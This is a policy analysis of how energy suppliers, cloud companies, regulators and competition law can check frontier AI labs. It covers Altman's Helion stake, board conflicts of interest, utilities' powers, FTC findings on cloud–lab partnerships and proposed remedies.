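Helion, a company in Everett, Washington, wants to produce electricity by nuclear fusion, which nobody has yet done commercially. Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and put $375 million of his own money into it in 2021. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, GeekWire reported. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI.

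Altman has promoted Helion to OpenAI several times. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports his testimony that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed a first agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power later.

Altman then proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Helion was short of cash and behind schedule on a promised breakthrough. The deal would have valued it at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. This would have raised the paper value of Altman's stake by more than $8 billion, to over $10 billion.

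OpenAI declined the proposal. Employees who reviewed it doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. But OpenAI did sign a second agreement, which lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about 26 times the capacity OpenAI's whole computing fleet used at the end of 2025.

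The 50 gigawatts is best read as an ambition. Business Today (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI would initially get about 12.5% of Helion's output. If that share still applied in 2035, Helion would have to produce 400 gigawatts, roughly four times the capacity of all US nuclear plants combined. OpenAI has not yet received any power from Helion. Microsoft signed its own contract with Helion in 2023 for delivery by 2028, but that date is now in doubt. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion is hedging on its timeline.

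The agreement has still been useful to Helion, which could show it to prospective investors. In June, Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly three times its previous one (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). The round later grew to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). If the June round diluted Altman in proportion to other shareholders, his stake is now worth about $4.6 billion.

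In October the US Commerce Department planned to invest $175 million more in a fusion company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly owns (Stenlund (2026), in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*). The same department tests frontier models, and in June it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. The sum is tiny for a government, so it probably won't affect how officials treat OpenAI, but they should disclose the investment when they make decisions about the lab.

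### What Altman's recusal covered

Altman told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he didn't sign it. He said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." He said he knew of the second agreement, in March 2026, but not its details. That month he left Helion's board so that the two companies could explore a larger partnership. He kept his shares and said he would stay out of the negotiations.

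Under this definition, a recused executive can still suggest a deal and recommend it to the people who will decide, who are either his employees or board members who rely on him for much of what they know. OpenAI's refusal to invest shows that they could say no, but the employees' fear of leaving a written record suggests the process made it hard to object openly.

The court also heard about Reddit, in which Altman once held a stake worth more than $600 million. He said he took part in OpenAI's 2024 negotiations with Reddit because the board asked him to and he knew the most about the dispute behind them. Other people were present, and the board was to approve the final terms. He called this a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal," though most people would expect a recused executive to stay out of the negotiations.

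Recusal also passes the decision to colleagues who may have the same conflict. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has invested in Helion too. The House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman that Brockman owns part of Altman's family fund.

The most important gap for safety is that Altman's recusal covers only deals with Helion. He still helps decide how fast OpenAI grows, and faster growth makes future sources of electricity more valuable. He told the court that securing energy and compute takes up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI. Supporting a cap on training compute might lower the value of his largest known investment. He has also borrowed against his start-up shares, according to Business Today, so a steep fall in their value could leave him short of cash.

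There is little evidence that Altman's stake in Helion has affected his decisions. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and shelved a finished model while he was in charge. His reputation also depends on OpenAI's success, which gives him a reason to grow the company whether or not Helion sells power. Helion probably adds little to that incentive, but OpenAI's directors need to know how much he has at stake before they accept his advice to build faster.

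Some of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023 felt that he hadn't disclosed enough about his personal investments for them to judge how those investments might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The new board tightened its conflict rules and set up an audit committee to review such cases, but OpenAI never published the details.

In May 2026, the House committee requested OpenAI's conflict policies and all documents about the audit committee, going back to 2015. Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission that month to examine OpenAI's filings before it sells shares to the public. The attorneys general wanted conflicts, material relationships and executives' transactions made public, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. OpenAI won the jury trial the same month, as Fortune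 (2026) reported, but the jury was deciding Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable origins, so investors can't learn from the verdict whether the conflict rules work. A public prospectus would probably reveal more than the trial did, as Anthropic's has about its suppliers.

### Oklo

Altman also became chairman of Oklo in 2015. The company is developing small reactors that use fission, the splitting of atoms that powers existing nuclear plants. He stepped down in April 2025, and Oklo said when it announced his departure that it might explore a partnership with OpenAI.

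No such deal seems to have followed by the time of the trial. A document shown in court listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held or had held a stake, and Oklo wasn't one of them. Oklo's April 2026 proxy statement to shareholders also doesn't list him among owners of more than 5%. He could still own a smaller stake, and just under 5% would have been worth about $620 million at the share price Oklo used for the end of 2025.

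The proxy statement also shows that Chris Wright left Oklo's board on 3 February 2025, the day he became US energy secretary. That October he asked federal regulators to speed up grid connections for data centres and other very large users. His request is weak evidence of favouritism, because he had promised to sell his Oklo shares on taking office and the policy helps the whole AI industry. His move from Oklo to government does show how closely personal ties connect the labs, the new nuclear companies and the officials who oversee electricity.

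### A director at OpenAI and BlackRock

Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, also sits on the board of BlackRock, one of the world's largest infrastructure investors. He leads Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which BlackRock bought in 2024.

GIP has interests at both ends of the power line:

- In October 2025 a group that includes GIP agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI belong to the partnership behind the deal, so OpenAI's director is investing alongside one of its fiercest rivals.
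- GIP and the investment firm KKR bought another data-centre company, CyrusOne, in 2022.
- GIP and a Canadian pension fund bought the owner of Minnesota Power, a regulated utility, in 2025.
- In March 2026 a group led by GIP and the Swedish investor EQT agreed to buy AES, which sells power to large technology companies and owns utilities in Indiana and Ohio.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a contract with Aligned or AES. If it negotiated one, Ogunlesi would have duties to both sides, and the usual remedy would be for him to recuse himself. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's rules require this, because the rules, which also apply to Altman, are unpublished.

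Ogunlesi also has a broader interest, because GIP gains when any lab rents more buildings and uses more electricity, much as a chip company with stakes in several labs does. A director in his position might prefer faster growth across the industry, even if OpenAI paid GIP nothing. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general partly address this, since its directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. But a vote on a new data centre doesn't look like a safety decision, even if it commits OpenAI to spending that later makes a pause harder.

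He also knows far more than most directors about how power contracts work. He could tell the board what it would cost to leave a site idle for six months, and which contract terms would lower that cost.

BlackRock is also Oklo's largest outside shareholder, with 8.29%. It reported the stake on a form meant for passive investors, and it owns shares in most large American companies, so the holding probably has little to do with OpenAI.

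### What a power company can see and do

A utility can measure a data centre's electricity use minute by minute, but it can't see what the chips are computing. The pattern of use offers some clues. Thousands of chips training one model tend to compute and pause at the same time, which makes the load swing sharply, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. But batteries can smooth out the swings, and many sites do both kinds of work.

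Meter data would be most useful for checking a complete shutdown. If a lab promised to shut down a one-gigawatt campus and the campus still drew 900 megawatts, the lab would clearly have broken its promise. A promise only to stop training there would be harder to check, because the lab could use the same chips to serve customers and the load might hardly change. A regulator would need the cloud operator's records to tell whether training had stopped.

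A power company would lose surprisingly little by cutting off a lab. Suppose it sells one gigawatt for three months at $60 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 megawatts × 2,190 hours × $60 = about $131 million

Nvidia's chief executive estimates that the company's hardware in a data centre of that size costs around $35 billion, or $1.75 billion every three months if spread over five years. The power company could idle that hardware for three months by giving up $131 million of sales, less than a thirteenth of the hardware's cost for that period. If it owned no shares in the lab, it would need a much smaller benefit than a chip or cloud company to make the suspension worthwhile.

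Utilities can't use this advantage because they have a duty to serve. If one disconnected OpenAI for skipping a safety test, the state commission could order the utility to restore service. The duty is generally sensible, since few people would want a local monopoly to decide whose business deserves electricity. A state could change the duty by law, for example by requiring very large customers to report training runs as a condition of connection. But utilities have no staff who could judge those reports, so an AI regulator would have to do it.

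### Who can hold up a data centre

Electricity still constrains labs, often for years at a time, but the people who make the decisions are considering other things.

| Control | Who decides in the United States | Effect on a lab | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The utility and regional grid operator, under state and federal rules | Can delay a site by years | Spare capacity, and who pays for new lines |
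| Permits | State or county environmental agencies; local governments for land use | Can block a plant or building | Pollution, noise, land use |
| Rates and special contracts | State utility commission | Sets minimum payments and deposits | Fairness to other customers |
| Emergency curtailment | The grid operator gives the order and utilities carry it out | Cuts power for hours | Risk of a wider blackout |

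In December 2025 Michigan's utility commission approved special contracts between the utility DTE and a subsidiary of Oracle for a data centre of about 1.4 gigawatts that will serve OpenAI. The contracts last at least 19 years, and the customer must pay for at least 80% of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. The commission wanted to keep households from paying for equipment that a departing data centre no longer needed. The rule also reduces what the operator saves on electricity when the site is idle, so it raises the cost of keeping a safety commitment to pause. The increase is small because chips cost so much more than power.

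Emergency curtailment is the closest thing to an off switch for a frontier data centre. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their load in an emergency. This equipment will make it technically possible to shut down a frontier data centre in Texas from outside. The operator may use it to prevent a wider blackout, but the law gives nobody the authority to use it because a model is dangerous.

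### Gas turbines in Memphis and Mississippi

Some data centres avoid several of these controls by making their own electricity. xAI did this at Colossus 1, the Memphis site that Anthropic now rents from SpaceX. When xAI opened the site in 2024, the grid could not yet supply enough power, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the city's power company, did not approve 150 megawatts for the site until that November.

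It at first ran them without air permits, arguing that temporary machines didn't need any. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15, and opponents appealed.

The argument then moved a few miles south to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had bought a former power plant to supply its next data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that the company could run trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without a permit. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on turbines in January 2026, and opponents read it as rejecting that exemption. Meanwhile, xAI had applied to install 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, more than that of many nuclear reactors.

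Supporters pointed to jobs and tax revenue from what the governor called the largest private investment in the state's history. At a public hearing in February, residents complained about noise and about smog in an area that already has unhealthy air. The state's permit board approved the turbines in March. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, arguing that the company had been running 27 turbines in Southaven illegally.

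Both sides argued about pollution, because that is what an air permit covers. While the application was pending, several governments were investigating xAI's Grok model for producing sexualised images of real people. The investigations raised a serious question about whether the company controlled its AI, but the permit board had no authority to consider it.

By generating its own power, xAI could start without waiting for a grid connection. A site that relies entirely on its own turbines also needs no special contract from a utility commission, and no utility meters its power use. Cutting it off in an emergency wouldn't help the grid operator, since it draws no power from the grid. These controls slowed construction and gave outsiders some information, though most were never meant to make AI safer.

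A lab that generates its own power on site still depends on other companies. It needs a gas pipeline and an air permit, and three manufacturers (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large gas turbines. Their waiting lists are long, so they have some choice over which customers to serve first. But xAI showed that a buyer can assemble a power plant from smaller rented machines, so a rule that covered only those three manufacturers would miss some sites.

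Turbines are also easy to detect. The Southern Environmental Law Center flew a thermal camera over Colossus 1 in 2025 and found at least 33 turbines giving off heat while the company had no permit for any. A government could use the same method to estimate how much power a private site was producing, without help from the lab or any supplier.

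## What competition law reaches

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has read the contracts behind three of the largest ties between labs and cloud companies, and British and European officials have reviewed the same deals. None of these regulators has undone a deal. They were looking for harm to competition, so they had little reason to ask whether a supplier could still act against a dangerous lab.

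### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can still use what it learns to open a formal investigation (Fortune, 2024).

The FTC's orders asked for information on the agreements, the reasons for them, their effects on product releases and oversight of the labs, and the companies' own analyses of competition. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Because staff had to protect trade secrets, they often report that at least one partnership contains a term without identifying which one.

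- **Equity.** The cloud companies held shares in the labs or rights to their profits. Some had considered the possibility of buying their partner outright.
- **Consultation and control.** At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. At least one lab effectively couldn't release a model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- **Required spending.** Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested. It had promised Amazon at least $4 billion, as much as Amazon's first investment.
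- **Sensitive information.** Cloud companies could see details of models, training methods, finances and customer numbers. One received weekly revenue figures, and one called its partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting what computing AI would need.

One cloud company wrote that building for its partner lab carried little risk, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if the lab ran out of money. It could presumably do the same if it suspended a lab over safety. This supports the earlier point that, while compute is scarce, a supplier with a large stake in a lab stands to lose more from a fall in the lab's value than from lost sales.

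The partnerships also gave cloud companies more knowledge of the labs than an ordinary provider has. A partner with engineers inside a lab might know, for example, whether the lab had run a particular safety test. The published findings cover commercial uses of this knowledge, such as planning data centres and improving rival models, but not whether a partner could warn an authority. The FTC demanded the full agreements, so it may already have the clauses that would answer this.

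All five commissioners voted to publish the study, according to the FTC. Lina Khan, then chair, warned that such partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of computing. But the two Republicans objected to the chapter on possible future harm. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three deals couldn't support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip the chapter or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI innovators.

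Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and also suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between cloud companies and labs restrict free speech. A cloud company that required a lab to block certain outputs for safety reasons might therefore have to defend that requirement to the FTC.

### What the FTC has done since

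Ferguson became FTC chair soon after the study came out. The FTC does not appear to have challenged any of the three partnerships since then, but it has continued a broad investigation of Microsoft that Fortune (2024) reported in November 2024. Among other things, it is examining why Microsoft cancelled some of its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, according to Sherrer's *Is Microsoft in Hot Water With The FTC* (2025). In early 2026 it sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI*, 2026). The FTC had announced no charges by early December.

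A second investigation is more about safety. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which tests frontier models, over the potential dangers of AI (Capelouto and Gold (2026), *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The day before, technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry (2026), *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents (Stanciuc (2026), *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

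The FTC could learn more by sending similar demands to the labs' cloud suppliers. The suppliers' records might show what they knew about each incident, when they learned it and whether a contract kept them from telling anyone.

The FTC is also less independent than when it began the study. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. A supplier that reports a lab to the FTC would therefore be reporting it to the administration that blacklisted Anthropic. That might discourage a supplier that wanted a problem fixed but didn't want the lab punished.

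### Shared directors and share purchases

Two parts of the Clayton Act, a US competition law from 1914, are directly relevant to these ties. Section 8 bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The government doesn't have to prove that the arrangement did harm. The ban covers only competitors, so if Microsoft sold servers to OpenAI and had no AI products of its own, one person could sit on both boards.

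Reid Hoffman, an investor, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Whether this broke the law depends on how much the two companies competed at the time. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report, after he had left. The FTC and the Justice Department discussed Section 8 in a January 2025 court filing, which Ferguson supported, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune (2025)). They argued that Section 8 can also cover board observers, but the courts haven't settled the question.

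Suppose Amazon put its chief executive on Anthropic's board. Both companies sell AI models, so Section 8 seems to apply. But it exempts cases where either company's competing sales are less than 2% of that company's total sales. Amazon's sales were about $700 billion in 2025, so its limit would be about $14 billion, and its own models probably bring in far less. The appointment might be legal unless a court also counted Amazon's sales of Claude, which compete with Anthropic's direct sales.

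Section 7 forbids a company from buying any shares in another if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner doesn't use them, "by voting or otherwise", to reduce competition.

The best precedent for the AI deals is the Supreme Court's 1957 ruling against du Pont, a chemical company that bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and became its main supplier of paint. The Court ruled that the stake violated Section 7 of the Clayton Act because it had helped du Pont win business that other suppliers might have got. The law can therefore reach a supplier's minority stake in a customer, even decades after the purchase.

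Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic would be a harder case for the government:

1. **Is it only an investment?** Probably not. Amazon sells Anthropic computing, develops chips with its help and has tied some of its money to the lab's computing capacity. The words "or otherwise" mean that a lack of votes doesn't settle the matter.
2. **Could it reduce competition?** Amazon might give Anthropic's rivals less computing, compete less hard with its own models, or use what it learns about Anthropic to improve them.
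3. **Is a substantial effect likely?** This is the weak point. Anthropic also buys from Google, Microsoft and others, and Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI.

Non-voting shares also make such deals easier for regulators to miss. American companies must notify the government before many large purchases of voting shares, but non-voting shares generally don't count towards the notification threshold. The FTC had to order the companies to produce their contracts partly because public statements left out so much.

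### Why the British and European reviews ended

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which requires much less than control. The smaller company must also have enough British sales, or the two together must have a large enough share of a market. None of the three deals the CMA reviewed met both requirements.

| Partnership | Review ended | Reason |
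|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million, and the companies' combined market share was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019, but had not moved from influence to control |

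The CMA therefore never decided whether the partnerships harmed competition, and it said its Microsoft decision did not mean that partnership raised no competition concerns. A similar review of Amazon's stake could go further today because Anthropic's sales are much larger and, since January 2025, the CMA has had wider powers to review deals by companies that already dominate a market. But the CMA would normally need a new deal to review, such as a large conversion of Amazon's notes into shares.

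The European Commission can review a share purchase as a merger only if the buyer gains lasting control. In June 2024 its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that Microsoft had not gained such control over OpenAI, though officials kept asking about the exclusive terms. Germany can review smaller stakes, but its competition authority concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had done too little business there to qualify for review when Microsoft invested. The FTC noted that France opened a broader inquiry into the market in February 2024.

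The United States came closest to breaking one of these ties in a case about internet search. After a judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, the Justice Department proposed in November 2024 that Google be required to sell its AI stakes, including its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money and help its larger rivals, including Google. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and instead asked for advance notice of future AI investments. Google has since invested far more in Anthropic.

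### What these laws leave out

Under competition law, officials consider whether a deal is likely to raise prices, keep out new companies or slow innovation. Suppose a cloud contract forbids the supplier from telling anyone about a lab's safety failures. The clause could be dangerous, but if it doesn't affect competition, officials have no grounds to object under Section 7.

A change that improves competition sometimes weakens a supplier's ability to check a lab by suspending service. When Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, competition improved, but OpenAI had less to fear from a suspension. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI would have needed many months to recover from one. The FTC found from changes in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so.

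A supplier that acts as a check on a lab could also appear to be attacking a competitor. If Amazon stopped selling a Claude model because it was dangerous, some customers might switch to Amazon's own models, and Anthropic could accuse Amazon of using safety as an excuse. American companies are usually free to choose whom they deal with, so Amazon might well win in court. Evidence from someone who didn't sell a competing product would still help.

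### When labs agree to slow down

Competition law can also discourage rival labs from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms this cooperation might take, including joint testing, sharing accident reports, pooling compute for safety work and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

American courts usually treat an agreement to delay new models much more harshly than an agreement to share a method for detecting jailbreaks. A joint delay restricts what customers can buy, while labs that share a safety method can still compete on price and quality. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Labs that defended a joint pause by saying competition makes AI dangerous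 would be making much the same argument.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Amodei had earlier published an essay calling for government mediation and a narrow legal waiver so that labs could discuss the pace of development. Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

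The consumers say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)), and US law triples damages in antitrust cases. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court finds that a three-month pause made the service worth 10% less to them. The harm would be $300 million and the award $900 million. A single lab could have to pay the full award, which is more than twice the $400 million in sales that OpenAI would lose in the earlier example of a two-month delay.

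Amodei's request has found little support in Washington. Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, though he was speaking for himself and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the labs' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest other ways to organise safety talks. These critics have a point, because a broad exemption could let the leading labs hold back newcomers or limit supply to raise prices.

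Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted official guidance. A lab can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue, and several experts thought this procedure suited the problem. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

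OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption from competition law, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed that year to share safety information. The legal risk is probably a real obstacle to a joint pause, but it is probably mostly an excuse for not sharing test results.

Competition law could also reach suppliers. A cloud company that decides on its own to refuse a dangerous training run is usually within its rights. But if Amazon persuaded Anthropic and OpenAI each to pause by promising that the other would do the same, a court could treat all three as parties to one agreement, much as an appeals court held Apple liable in 2015 for organising book publishers' agreement to raise e-book prices. A supplier with shares in both labs is well placed to arrange a joint pause, but it would be wise to ask the government first.

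### What each remedy would change

Several remedies could make supplier checks stronger or less necessary. They affect a supplier's incentives, its knowledge of the lab and its freedom to act in different ways:

| Remedy | Incentive to act | Knowledge of the lab | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing suppliers' rights | Slightly stronger | No change | No change |
| Capping stakes | Stronger | Possibly less | No change |
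| Banning observer seats | Little change | Less | Little change |
| Separating cloud and model businesses | Fewer mixed motives | Possibly less | No change |
| Protecting reports | Slightly stronger | No change, or less if labs share less | Greater |
| Using independent checkers | Matters less | Still needed | Matters less |

Disclosure is the cheapest option. Labs and suppliers could leave out prices and publish the clauses that let a supplier suspend service, receive safety information or report a danger. Outsiders could then check claims like Musk's about taking back SpaceX's computers. Companies would object that rivals could learn their bargaining positions and that attackers might learn about their security. Those concerns justify redacting some details, but not hiding whether a right to report exists.

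**A cap on stakes** would make it easier for a supplier to justify acting. In the earlier example of a suspension, cutting the supplier's stake from 14.6% to 5% would roughly halve the gain it needs. But to reach 5% of Anthropic, Amazon would have had to sell about $106 billion of shares at the offer price, more than the public bought in the whole offering. The cap would also have to count convertible notes, or Amazon could keep most of its exposure through them.

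Opponents say a cap would deprive labs of money and protect the companies that already have plenty. This was a strong argument in 2024, when the FTC found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of funds and computing for the labs it studied. The argument is weaker for Anthropic now that the company can sell shares to the public, but a new lab might still need a cloud company's money. A cap on future purchases would do less damage than a forced sale.

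**A ban on observer seats** might do more harm than good. It would protect competition by keeping suppliers out of a lab's private discussions, but an observer might also be the first outsider to hear that the lab had skipped a safety test. A ban also might not stop sensitive information from reaching a competitor, since OpenAI replaced Microsoft's seat with regular meetings for its partners. A rule on what observers may do with commercial information would be better, especially if it let them report safety problems.

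**Separating cloud companies from model businesses** would be the most far-reaching measure. In 1906, the US Congress similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. If Amazon sold no models of its own, it would have less reason to hurt Anthropic, and people would be more likely to believe it when it cited safety as a reason to refuse service. Google would have to split from DeepMind, which would then have an outside cloud supplier for the first time.

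The split would be slow and expensive, and could lose the benefits of designing chips and models together. It also wouldn't solve the ownership problem on its own, because a separate cloud company could still buy shares in labs. Supplier checks alone don't justify such a large change, though competition concerns may.

Protected reporting channels would most directly address the gap in competition law. American banks have a similar arrangement for suspicious transfers. The law shields them from lawsuits over their reports and bars them from telling the customer. A cloud company could have the same protection from lawsuits when it gives government testers evidence of a serious danger, even if its contract requires confidentiality.

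California's SB 53 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but it does not appear to cover a cloud company's staff. The state also accepts reports of serious incidents from the public, but a supplier that sent one might still face a breach-of-contract claim.

Keeping reports confidential would also help a supplier that owns shares in the lab, because the lab could fix the problem before investors heard about it, which might prevent much of the supplier's loss. A legal duty to report would help further, because an executive could tell shareholders that the law required the report. In the Fable 5 case, a reporting channel that went first to technical staff and normally gave the lab time to respond might have led to a better filter without a shutdown.

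The main drawbacks are false alarms and lost trust. Banks file millions of reports a year, partly to protect themselves, and investigators can't follow up on most of them. There are few frontier labs, so there would be far fewer reports, but labs might stop telling suppliers about problems. A rival could also file a misleading report, so the protection should cover only reports made in good faith.

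Independent testing would make safety depend less on suppliers' motives. Amodei wants frontier models to undergo mandatory technical testing, as aircraft do. David Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He warned that it would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits (Fortune, 2026). Delays are a serious problem if testers are short of staff, but deadlines and enough funding would reduce them.

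Testers' independence also depends on who pays them. If labs choose and pay their own testers, a tester that wants more work has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. A levy on large training runs could fund testers that the labs don't choose. These testers would still need suppliers' records to find runs that a lab hadn't declared. Suppliers would have to hand over the records, but someone with no shares in the lab would decide whether to stop a run.
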